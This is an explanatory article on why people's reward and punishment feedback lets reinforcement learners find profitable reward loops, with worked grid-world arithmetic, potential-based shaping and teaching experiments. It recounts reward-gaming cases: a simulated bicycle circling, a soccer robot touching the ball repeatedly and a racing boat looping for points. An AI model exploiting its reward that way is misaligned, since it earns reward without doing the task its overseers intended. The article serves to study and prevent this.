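# Why people fail to train reinforcement learners with reward and punishment: reward loops and the distance from optimal teaching

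## Rewards, policies and two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, but a person can also watch the program and reward or punish each move, much as an owner trains a dog. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dog called Fido to show how this can go wrong. Fido's owner wants him to follow a garden path into the house and keep off the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit every time he moves toward the house along the path. Fido eventually learns the whole route if he takes the biscuits as a sign that he is doing the right thing. But if he only wants biscuits, he walks back and forth along the path to earn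 more and never goes in.

The dog can earn more biscuits by pacing than by going inside. A step away from the house earns nothing, but it puts him where he can earn again, whereas going inside ends the supply. On a path of four steps, the obedient dog collects four biscuits and is finished. The pacing dog gets his fifth on the ninth step and can keep earning more. Ho and colleagues call a profitable loop of this kind a positive reward cycle. The owner's feedback looked sensible, since she rewarded only moves that she wanted to see. Why it fails to teach depends on what the learner does with the feedback, and explaining this exactly requires a few terms.

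### States, actions and the discounted return

A *state* is the learner's situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. For Fido, it is the tile he is standing on. An *action* is a move the learner can make in that state. Fido can move one tile up, down, left or right. Each action leads to a new state and brings a *reward*, a single number that can be negative, so the term also covers punishment. Ho and colleagues use numbers from −1 to 1; praise might count as 0.5 and an electric shock as −1. When a person chooses the reward, that person is the *teacher* and the reward is called *feedback*.

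A *policy* specifies which action the learner takes in each state, and the *target policy* is the one the teacher wants it to learn. Under Fido's target policy, he steps toward the house from every tile of the path. Because a policy covers every state, it also specifies how he gets out of the flowerbeds if he strays into them.

The states, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A dog on the third tile faces the same prospects whether he is there for the first time or the fortieth. If the owner gives him a biscuit for every forward step, the fortieth biscuit on that tile counts as much as the first.

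A reinforcement learner tries to make the *return* as large as possible. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each further step of delay. Suppose Fido can either take one biscuit on his next step and get nothing afterward, or walk two steps for nothing and get two biscuits on the third. The quick biscuit is worth 1 at any discount factor. The two later biscuits are worth 2γ², which is 1.62 if γ is 0.9 and 0.5 if γ is 0.5. Fido waits for the two biscuits if γ is above about 0.71 and takes the quick one if it is lower.

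When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call a learner with a discount factor at or near 0 *myopic*. At the other end, when γ is 1, delay costs nothing, and in a task without an end the return may grow without limit. Between the extremes, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a γ of 0.9 and 100 for a γ of 0.99. The same fraction gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead the learner looks. (Some authors call γ itself the "discount rate"; others keep that name for the steepness of the discounting, which falls as γ rises.)

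Whether the task ends also matters. In an *episodic* task, the learner acts until it reaches a terminal state and then starts again, and rewards from the new episode don't count toward the return of the old one. A *continuing* task goes on without resets. Fido's lesson is episodic, with the house as its terminal state, so each time he enters the house he gives up any reward he could still have earned on the path.

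### Learning from experience and planning with a map

A learner that knew the return of every action could simply take the best one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that dates from 1989, estimates these returns from experience. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s: the return to expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterward. After every move it corrects an entry:

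Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for any action in that state. The square bracket is the difference between what the action now appears to be worth and the table's current entry for it. What the action appears to be worth is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The *learning rate* α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much one new experience changes the stored estimate.

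Suppose Fido stands on the second tile of the path and steps forward to the third. The table holds 0.2 for that step, the owner gives a biscuit worth 1, and the largest entry for the third tile is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the update runs:

Q(second tile, forward) ← 0.2 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2] = 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.34 = 0.87

If he now steps back to the second tile, he gets no biscuit. But the second tile now has an entry of 0.87, so the entry for stepping back, if it was 0, rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.87, or about 0.39. The owner never rewarded that step, but it gained value because it leads to a place where he can get biscuits.

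Q-learning's table is guaranteed to converge on the true values for the policy with the highest return, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. So if pacing brings the higher return, longer training only makes the dog surer of it. Ho and colleagues use a version of the algorithm with *eligibility traces*, a fading record of recent states and actions that lets one reward correct several earlier entries at once. The traces speed up learning but don't change the values the table converges on.

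Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning that its table doesn't record where a step leads. A *model-based* learner knows or learns where actions lead and plans with that knowledge. The one that Ho and colleagues describe starts with a complete and correct map of the garden, so it only has to learn what feedback the teacher gives for each move. It stores an estimate of the feedback for each action in each state and moves that estimate by the fraction α toward the feedback it receives. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, one biscuit worth 1 raises the estimate for a step to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75. The learner then uses the map and these estimates to compute the value of every state. For each action available in a state, it adds the estimated feedback to γ times the value of the state where that action leads. The largest sum is the state's value.

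Psychologists see a counterpart to each method in animals and people. Model-free learning resembles operant conditioning, in which rewarded behavior becomes more frequent, and model-based learning resembles deliberate planning toward a goal. In the garden, the two differ mainly in speed. A model-free dog has to pace for a while before the entries for stepping back grow. A model-based dog that has had a biscuit or two can work out from the map that stepping back makes another biscuit possible, even if he has never stepped back before. With enough experience, both learn whatever behavior brings the highest return. Ho and colleagues therefore treat the profitable loop as a problem for every reward-maximizing learner, meaning any learner that treats feedback as a quantity to maximize over time.

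Either kind of learner also needs to try actions that do not yet look good. Otherwise, a dog that happens to get a biscuit for his first move might keep repeating it and never find out what the other moves earn. In a common method called *ε-greedy* exploration (ε is the Greek letter epsilon), the learner usually takes the action that looks best so far but, with a small probability ε, picks from all the actions at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are four actions, it takes the best-looking one 92.5 percent of the time, since the random pick sometimes falls on that action too. Exploration will sometimes lead Fido into the house, but it will not stop him pacing if entering earns one biscuit like any other forward step, because he learns only that going in earns one biscuit and ends the episode.

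### When a person supplies the reward

A designer who wants a program to leave a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step. This reward specifies the goal but not how to reach it, and it stays the same however the program behaves. A live teacher, by contrast, reacts a moment late, and her standards may shift during the session. She can also use her feedback to convey the goal, the exact way to reach it, or a mixture of the two.

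In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) explain what can go wrong by distinguishing two objectives. The *task objective* is what the teacher wants done, which the learner has no access to. The *learning objective* is what the algorithm is meant to maximize, which its designer chooses. In their example, a woman's task objective is for a robot to come to her, so she rewards every movement that fits this aim and no others. The learning objective might be to find the policy with the largest expected sum of her future rewards. If her rewards stop once the robot arrives, it may collect more reward by continuing to approach without ever reaching her.

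A learner's performance can therefore be measured in two ways, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. Knox and Stone call a policy *MDP optimal* if it maximizes the return and *task optimal* if it best serves the teacher's purpose. The pacing dog's policy is MDP optimal but not task optimal. When a lesson fails, a learner that has not yet found the MDP optimal policy may just need more practice, but one that has found it needs different feedback or a different learning objective.

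Ho and colleagues point out that a learner that collects reward and a learner that reads it as a message do the same thing when the whole behavior is one choice, such as pressing a particular lever once. The two learners begin to differ when one action determines what the learner can earn with the next. An *action-signaling* learner treats feedback as evidence about whether the action was the one the teacher wanted, so it would interpret the owner's biscuits as she intended.

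A designer can also keep reward maximization but change the learning objective by changing the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0, the same biscuits that sent Fido pacing will bring him into the house, because he considers only the next biscuit, and on every tile of the path a forward step earns 1 and a backward step 0. The mathematics is also easier, because the learner only has to predict what the teacher will give for each action instead of estimating long-run returns. This is an ordinary problem of learning from labeled examples. The drawback, according to Knox and Stone, is that feedback to such a learner can convey a policy but not the more general aim behind it, so the teacher has to micromanage.

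With γ at 1, the teacher need only give a reward of 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step to define the task, and the learner can then look for the shortest route itself. It may find a better route than the teacher knows, and if something blocks the usual path, it can look for another because the goal is still the same. But this works only if the teacher gives that kind of feedback, and Fido's owner does not. Knox and Stone think designers should choose a discount factor that suits the feedback people naturally give, rather than assume that people will fit their feedback to the algorithm. They grant that teachers can take instruction and do seem to adapt to the learner, but say some intuitively appealing algorithms may not work with human teachers even after instruction and practice.

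## How a loop of rewards can beat finishing the task

Programmers made the same mistake as Fido's owner when training machines, long before psychologists studied it in teachers. A program that earns its only reward at the end of a long task has little to learn from, so programmers often add smaller rewards for moves that seem to help. They call this *shaping*, a term from behavioral psychology. The extra rewards are meant only to speed up learning, but sometimes they let the program earn more by doing something other than finishing the task.

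### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing stage. At every time step, the program received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of that tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven meters. Across 40 separately trained programs, a program fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point the training stopped.

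With this kind of feedback, a program can't accumulate reward by repeating a loop. The best total it can get is 0, and only if it never falls. But the same feedback gives the program no reason to ride anywhere in particular. To get it to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding toward the goal and at first did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose the goal is far off and the bicycle rides in a circle ten meters across. Half of each lap brings it ten meters closer to the goal, which is rewarded, and the other half takes it ten meters back, which isn't penalized. Every lap therefore earns as much reward as riding ten meters straight toward the goal, and there is no limit on laps. Riding in a steady circle is also stable, so the program was less likely to fall.

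*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses the bicycle along with a soccer robot. The robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since a team has to have the ball to score. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a later case from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, its program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It kept doing this even though the boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed.

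The bicycle's loop earned a net reward because riding away from the goal wasn't punished. But a loop can earn a net reward even when the teacher punishes every wrong move, as we can check by counting every move in a small enough garden.

### The garden, move by move

Ho and colleagues set their teaching task on a three-by-three grid of tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. He should walk up two tiles and then right two, staying off the four garden tiles at the bottom right. The episode ends when he enters the house. The number after each tile is its distance from the house in moves.

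| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | third tile (2) | fourth tile (1) | house (0) |
| Middle | second tile (3) | garden (2) | garden (1) |
| Bottom | start (4) | garden (3) | garden (2) |

Suppose the teacher judges each move as right or wrong. She gives +1 for each correct step along the path and +1 for leaving the garden, because a dog in the flowerbeds ought to get out. Every other move earns −1, including a step back along the path, for which the owner with the biscuits gave nothing. Pacing back and forth no longer earns a net reward, because each step back cancels the reward for a step forward.

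Fido can still make a profit by going around through the garden. From the start he walks up, up, right, down, down and left, which brings him back to where he began:

+1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +2

There is also a shorter loop. From the third tile he walks right, down, left and up:

+1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = +2

The short loop gives Fido the same net reward in four moves instead of six. He loses 1 for stepping into the garden and gains 1 for stepping out, so crossing it leaves his total unchanged. The crossing takes him from the fourth tile back to the second, where he can earn the next two rewards again. The teacher punished the wrong move and rewarded the right ones, so each of her judgments makes sense on its own.

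To find out whether looping beats going home, we have to compare their returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target path is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44

A dog who prefers the short loop first steps up to the second tile and then repeats up, right, down, left for ever. Counted from the second tile, one round is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.819. Each later round starts four moves after the one before, so it counts for 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, times as much. All the rounds together are worth 1.819/(1 − 0.656) = 5.29. Adding the first step and discounting the rest by one move gives

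1 + 0.9 × 5.29 = 5.76

So the dog who never goes home does better by about two thirds. The comparison changes with the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Target path | Short loop for ever | Long loop for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 2.53 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| 0.8 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 5.76 | 4.09 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 50.75 | 34.01 |

The exact point where looping takes over is easiest to find on the fourth tile, where Fido has to choose. If he enters the house, he gets 1 and the episode ends. If he goes around the short loop once and then enters, he gets −1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. The detour is better when

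γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 2

which is true once γ exceeds about 0.74. After one round he stands on the same tile with the same choice in front of him, so if one round is worth making, so is the next, and he never goes in. The long loop begins with two punishments in a row, and it beats the path only above about 0.87.

A more lenient teacher gives Fido an even better reason to stay outside. Suppose she gives +1 whenever he steps onto a path tile or into the house, from any direction, because she considers being on the path good behavior. He can then earn +1 on every move by pacing between two tiles, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, while walking home along the path is still worth 3.44. Pacing is worth more at any discount factor above 0, because it earns the same four rewards as walking home and then keeps earning more. At a discount factor of 0 the two tie, so a myopic dog has no reason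 to prefer a step forward to a step back, whereas under the stricter teacher he walks straight home.

When γ is below 1, looping forever has a finite value, but at γ = 0.99 the short loop is worth almost 13 times as much as the path.

### When a loop defeats the lesson

In their main text, Ho and colleagues describe a positive reward cycle as a sequence of moves that returns to its first state with a net gain. Their appendix contains a stricter definition, and the difference matters. It takes in everything that affects what the learner will do: the teacher's feedback, the discount factor, the learner's horizon (how many steps ahead it plans, possibly without limit) and any *intrinsic rewards*, which the learner gets from the activity itself. Given these, a sequence of moves is a positive reward cycle if it meets three conditions:

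- it comes back to the state where it began;
- at least one of its moves departs from the target policy;
- its discounted total, up to the horizon, is greater than the target policy would earn from the same state.

The requirement to depart from the target policy excludes loops that the teacher wants. If she were training Fido to patrol the path, for example, she would want him to walk back and forth. When the target is a single trip to the house, any return to an earlier tile involves at least one wrong move.

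The comparison with the target policy matters most, because a loop can have a positive return and still be a bad choice. At a discount factor of 0.5, one round of the short loop, counted from the second tile, is worth 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.375. But repeating it forever gives a dog at the start only 1.73, against 1.88 for going home, so the loop does no harm. Discounting also makes the loop's value depend on where the counting begins. From the fourth tile, the same four moves are worth −1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = −0.125, because the punishment now comes first. Comparing the loop with the target policy from the tile where Fido must decide avoids this ambiguity.

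From the definition, Ho and colleagues prove that a positive reward cycle prevents the learner from learning the target policy if the teacher's feedback stays the same throughout and the learner converges on the policy with the highest return. Such a learner ends up with a policy that earns the most possible from every state. With a positive reward cycle, the target policy earns less than some other policy from at least one state, so the learner ends up with a different policy.

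The theorem describes what the learner does once learning is over. Before then, a dog who has not yet discovered the loop may walk home correctly for many episodes, and his owner may think that the lesson has worked. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a teacher sees the dog circling, stops rewarding the moves involved and rescues the lesson. Ho and colleagues prove their result only for feedback that stays fixed, but they say that the idea extends to feedback that changes over time, and cite later generalizations of Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem.

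Intrinsic rewards can make a loop more or less rewarding. The short loop gives Fido a total of +2 over four moves, so without discounting, it stops being worthwhile if the effort of each move subtracts more than 0.5. A dog who enjoys the flowerbeds would need more discouragement. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues treat the learner as caring only about feedback.

The problem also remains when there is a deadline. Suppose Fido knows that a lesson lasts at most eight moves, and he does not discount future rewards. He can walk up, up and right, go down and left through the garden, and then take the path from the second tile into the house. He arrives on the eighth move with a total reward of 6 instead of 4. With ten moves he could fit in the long loop for the same total. If every path tile gives a reward, he needs only six moves to get 6, because he can step back once and forward again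 before going in. He reaches the house in all these cases, so a teacher who checked only for that would miss the detour.

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a teacher can avoid every profitable loop and still fail. If she rewards Fido only for entering the house and gives no feedback about the flowerbeds, no loop gains him anything. But going right, right, up, up through the flowerbeds also takes four moves and earns as much as the path, so he has no reason to keep off the flowers.

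### Paying less, punishing more, or waiting until the end

A teacher can make looping unprofitable by reducing the rewards along the way. Suppose she still gives +1 for entering the house and −1 for a wrong move, but gives a smaller reward, r, for the other correct moves and for leaving the garden. Without discounting, the short loop nets 3r − 1 and the long loop 4r − 2, so Fido gains nothing from the short loop when r is a third or less. At r = 0.25, he loses 0.25 on each short loop and 1 on each long one, while the path earns him 1.75. With a discount factor of 0.9, any r up to about 0.55 is safe. Ho and colleagues note that a teacher can always remove positive reward cycles by reducing intermediate rewards, so whether people do this is a good test of whether they are using feedback as an incentive.

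She could also leave the rewards at 1 and punish the garden more heavily. If each step onto a garden tile is punished by p, the short loop nets 3 − p and the long loop 4 − 2p. The punishment has to exceed 3 for a dog who does not discount, or about 2.1 for one with a discount factor of 0.9. It has to be this much larger than the reward for a correct step because one punishment must outweigh three rewards on every round. If she only stops rewarding Fido for leaving the garden and keeps the other original values, the short loop still nets +1.

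A teacher who is already giving −1, the lowest value that Ho and colleagues allow, cannot triple the punishment. She can instead divide all the rewards by a little more than three. This has the same effect as multiplying the punishment by that number, because multiplying every reward and punishment by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

The most thorough remedy is to give no reward until Fido enters the house, and to punish him for stepping onto the flowers. With +1 for the house, −1 for each garden tile and 0 for everything else, the short loop earns him −1 and the long loop −2. Pacing on the path earns 0, but discounting makes the delay count against him. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight home is worth 0.73 from the start, but only 0.59 if he steps back once on the way and arrives two moves later. A dog who doesn't discount would lose nothing by dawdling,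 so the teacher would have to add a small penalty for each step if she wanted him to hurry.

This feedback gives Fido little guidance at first. A dog who wanders at random over the nine tiles takes 18 moves on average to reach the house for the first time, and until then the only thing he is taught is to keep off the flowers. That is tolerable with nine tiles, but it would be hopeless for a wobbling bicycle far from its goal, which is why designers turn to shaping.

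Ho and colleagues show that a reward at the house and punishments in the garden are also poor feedback for an action-signaling learner. The learner cannot work out from them which way the teacher wants it to walk along the path. A teacher who judges every move gives this learner what it needs, but the same judgments send a reward-maximizing learner around the loop.

### Paying for a change in score

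Another solution keeps the step-by-step guidance but makes the rewards around any loop add up to zero. The teacher gives every tile a score, with higher scores for better places, and rewards Fido with the change in score when he moves. He gets 2 for moving from a tile with score 3 to one with score 5, and loses 2 if he goes back. Researchers call the score a *potential*, usually written Φ (the Greek letter phi), and the method is called potential-based shaping.

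To see what a longer walk earns, ignore discounting for a moment and add up the payments from state s₀ to state sₙ:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the walk begins and ends. A loop begins and ends on the same tile, so its total is 0 regardless of the scores the teacher chose or the route the dog took.

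In the garden, the natural score is minus the distance to the house: −4 at the start, −3 on the second tile, and so on up to 0 at the house. Each move closer earns 1 and each move farther away costs 1. The short loop becomes

+1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

and the long loop becomes

+1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0

Only one kind of move in these loops now earns a different reward than it did from the teacher who judged each move. When Fido leaves the garden to the left, he gets out of the flowers but also moves away from the house. The judging teacher gave him +1 for this, and now he gets −1. The same method would have fixed the bicycle's reward, since the bicycle would have lost as much in half of each lap as it earned in the other half.

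The reward must be for a change in score. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with what it calls direct reward shaping, in which the learner receives the score itself at every step. Suppose the teacher adds 4 to all the scores, so that the third tile has 2, the fourth 3 and the house 4, and gives Fido the score of each tile he steps onto. From the fourth tile, entering the house earns him 4 once. Pacing back to the third tile and forward again earns him 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, which is worth about 24.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. Fido therefore gets more reward by staying out of the house, even though the scores rank the tiles correctly.

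With discounting, the rule needs one adjustment. The payment for moving from s to s′ becomes

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before it, so the factor γ makes the intermediate scores cancel. After n moves, the discounted total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the house has a score of 0, a dog who reaches it has collected −Φ(s₀). A dog who circles for ever collects the same total, because γⁿ shrinks toward 0. The start has a score of −4, so both dogs collect 4 from there.

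A single round of a loop can still look worthwhile under this rule. If Fido is on the fourth tile and the discount factor is 0.9, going in at once earns him 1. Going around the short loop first earns 0.34 but delays the reward for going in by four moves, which reduces its value from 1 to 0.66. The 0.34 exactly makes up for that loss, so the total is still 1.

This leads to the main result of Ng and colleagues, which is that adding potential-based shaping to a task's existing rewards does not change the best policy. From any state s, the shaping changes the return of every available action by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same. If stepping forward was better than stepping back by 0.2 before shaping, it is still better by 0.2 afterward. This is true for any choice of scores, although bad scores may slow the learner down.

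Shaping is guaranteed not to change the ranking of actions, so it cannot create one either. If the distance scores are the only feedback, Fido gets a total of 4 for taking the path, 4 for trampling through the garden to the house and, with discounting, 4 for circling forever. The teacher still has to supply a reward that defines the task. If she adds +1 for reaching the house and −1 for each garden tile, then without discounting the path earns 5, the route right, right, up, up earns 2, and each short loop loses 1. The task reward then determines which behavior is best, and the shaping helps Fido find it.

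For the same reason, shaping can't fix a task reward that is wrong. In the boat race, OpenAI's program had to maximize points for the targets, and circling in the lagoon earned many of them. Potential-based shaping for progress around the course might have drawn the boat toward the finish line early in training, but it would not have made finishing worth more than circling.

Ng and colleagues also show that the potential form is necessary when the designer makes no further assumptions about the task, because any other added reward may then change the best policy. So a designer who doesn't know where actions lead or what the task rewards are can be sure only of potential-based shaping, apart from rescaling the rewards. In a known task, other additions may be safe. For example, giving Fido 0.25 for each correct step and for leaving the garden adds 0.75 on every round of the short loop, which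 no set of scores could do. But he also loses 1 for stepping onto the flowers, so he still gains nothing by repeating the loop. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the earlier result by characterizing every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

Ng and colleagues give designers methods for building scores from the distance to a goal or from subgoals along the way. A computer program can then easily calculate the rewards by looking up two scores and subtracting. A live teacher would find this harder. She has to judge where the dog is instead of what he does, and take back the full amount whenever he loses ground, even if he has just left the flowerbed as told. For the exact guarantee, she also needs to know the learner's discount factor.

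The most helpful scores would seem even stranger to someone training a dog with biscuits. Suppose the teacher scores each tile by the best return Fido could get from it. With +1 for the house, −1 for each garden tile and a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are 0.73 at the start, then 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along the path. The house, where the episode ends, has a score of 0. A step from the third tile to the fourth earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, which is 0. Entering the house earns the task reward of 1 minus the fourth tile's score of 1, which is also 0. Stepping back from the fourth tile gives −0.19, and stepping from there into the garden gives −1.19. Fido could learn the whole route from these numbers even if he considered only immediate rewards, because the correct move has the highest one in every state. But the teacher would punish mistakes and never give a biscuit for a correct move, which almost nobody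 who taught in this garden did.

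## What feedback people give to single moves and to an improving dog

The first people to teach in this garden were 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. Ho and colleagues paid them a dollar each and analyzed the feedback of 39, excluding one because of a technical error. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, had already reported this experiment and a later one with a dog that improves. Ho's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, adds results for individual teachers.

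### One move from each dog

The teachers had to help train 24 dogs, each of which had to learn to go into the house on its own by staying on the path and out of the garden. They saw each dog make only one move. There are 24 possible moves on the map, two from each corner tile, three from each edge tile and four from the center, and every teacher judged all of them. The order was random, except that no dog started where the last one had stopped, so that the moves would not look like one long walk.

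After each move, the teacher set a slider with five marks: a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (0.5) and a few treats (1). The slider started at "doing nothing", and the instructions described the scale as balanced. Teachers could choose any point on the slider, but 79 percent of their settings fell within 0.05 of a mark. They used reward and punishment about equally.

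This procedure gives a complete record of what each teacher would pay for every move, including moves that a real dog might never try. But adding up the numbers around a loop assumes that a shock and a few treats cancel out exactly, and a teacher might not think so. Ho and colleagues therefore asked the teachers afterward whether a dog would rather have certain mixtures of punishment and reward or nothing at all. They called the treats a biscuit. The 39 teachers answered as follows:

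| Mixture | Dog prefers nothing | No preference | Dog prefers the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scoldings, 2 praises | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 scoldings, 3 praises | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 scoldings, 4 praises | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 scoldings, 1 biscuit | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 shock, 1 biscuit | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 shock, 2 biscuits | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 1 shock, 2 praises | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 shock, 3 praises | 16 | 1 | 22 |

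Most teachers thought that praise more than made up for an equal number of scoldings, although the two cancel on the slider. They were more divided about shocks. Of the 39 teachers, 35 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four later praises. This suggests they thought a dog looks far enough ahead to make that trade, which for a dog that discounts requires a discount factor above about 0.79. If a teacher judges every move at full strength, a discount factor of about 0.74 is already enough to make the four-move loop through the garden more rewarding than going home.

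### Two ways of finding the loops

Ho and colleagues first looked for loops that were profitable by the teachers' own account. They checked five loops. Three were pacing back and forth between neighboring path tiles, and the other two were the four-move and six-move loops through the garden. Pacing counted as profitable if the teacher rewarded both the step forward and the step back. For the garden loops, they matched each teacher's feedback with that teacher's answers about mixtures.

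Suppose a teacher scolds the dog for entering the garden and praises the other three moves of the short loop. If she also said that a dog would welcome two scoldings followed by three praises, then it should also welcome one scolding and three praises, so the loop counts as profitable. This method needs no assumption about the discount factor or about how many praises a biscuit is worth. It found that 36 of the 39 teachers produced at least one profitable loop. It probably missed some garden loops, because it could match only settings close to the marks on the slider.

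The second method treated the slider values as literal rewards. For each teacher, Ho and colleagues calculated the policy that would earn a dog the most reward, traced the path of a dog following that policy, and checked whether it returned to a tile it had already visited instead of going home. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dog did so under the feedback of 38 of the 39 teachers, and the result held across a range of other discount factors.

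They also added up the feedback for the six-move loop, which they had picked in advance as the one a teacher who judges every move would create. The total was +1.20 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). A teacher who gave the full +1 or −1 for every move would have given a total of +2. In the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues reported that 36 of the 39 teachers made this loop profitable. The count for the five loops together is also 36, but this is a coincidence because the two counts use different tests.

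The two methods support each other because the first doesn't use the slider's numbers and the second doesn't use the teachers' opinions about dogs. Neither shows whether the teachers foresaw the loops. Ho and colleagues write that teachers produced them "knowingly", and they are right to put the word in quotation marks. A teacher may believe that a dog would enjoy two scoldings and four praises without noticing that her own feedback lets it collect them repeatedly.

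### Judging the move or judging the tile

The average hides two quite different ways of teaching. Ho and colleagues wrote each teacher's feedback as a list of 22 numbers, one for each move except the two that start from the house. They compared each pair of teachers by adding up the differences between their numbers for each move, then used a program to group the most similar lists. The program found groups of 15 and 16 teachers, with the other eight spread over several small groups.

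The group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as Ho and colleagues had expected of people who use feedback to tell the learner whether an action was right.

The group of 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto a permitted tile from any direction, so a dog that turned around on the path and walked away from the house still got a reward. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*. Like the lenient teacher in the worked example, these teachers let a dog earn rewards by pacing on the path, which takes less foresight than looping through the garden.

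Before the task began, teachers had to describe in their own words what the dogs should learn, and 11 of the 16 state trainers mentioned going to the house, so misunderstanding the task does not fully explain their feedback. The wording of the instructions may still have encouraged it. The instructions were to get the dog into the house "by staying along the path", and a dog that walks backward along the path is staying on it.

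State training counts against the idea that people use rewards as incentives, but it also fits the rival idea, that a reward means "correct", less well than the other pattern does. A learner that takes each reward to mean "this was the right action" would conclude from a state trainer's rewards that forward and backward are both right. It could learn to keep off the flowers, but not which way to walk. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their hypotheses predicted state training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the incentive idea than for the idea that a reward means "correct".

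The sizes of the groups depend somewhat on the method. The 2015 analysis of the same teachers measured the distance between lists differently and got two groups of 17 and a remainder of five. Both patterns still appeared, and only one teacher in the remainder gave feedback that suited a reward-maximizing learner.

### Replacing praise with a rub

A skeptic could object that the slider mixes two kinds of feedback. The shock and biscuit at its ends are classic tools of conditioning, while the scolding and praise in the middle are things we say to someone. Teachers may have treated the ends as incentives and the middle as messages, in which case the reward loops would be an artifact of mixing the two.

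In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues repeated the procedure with 80 new teachers and two new scales. Half of the teachers used a purely physical scale, which replaced scolding with a tap and praise with a rub. The other half used a purely verbal scale, which ran from harsh scolding to strong praise. Both groups also answered questions about mixtures, worded to match their scale.

Thirty-six of the 40 teachers with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale created a loop that was profitable by their own account of what a dog would like. The two groups' numerical feedback for individual moves did not differ detectably either. The largest gap was in loops through the garden, which 27 teachers created with the physical scale and 22 with the verbal one. With 40 teachers per group, this gap could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest real difference.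 It does rule out the mixed scale as the source of the loops, because they were just as common without it.

### A dog that improves by script

A teacher who judges 24 dogs on one move each has no reason to change her feedback. With a single dog, she could reward it generously at first to get it moving, then reduce the rewards once it knows the way. Animal trainers do something like this when they wean an animal off treats. If teachers did the same, the loops in the first experiment might be limited to early lessons and do no harm.

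To test this, Ho and colleagues had each teacher train one dog over several "game days", but they scripted the dog's behavior. Every teacher saw the same moves whatever feedback she gave, so differences in feedback could not come from differences in the dog. Each day the dog started at the bottom left and walked until it reached the house or had made six moves.

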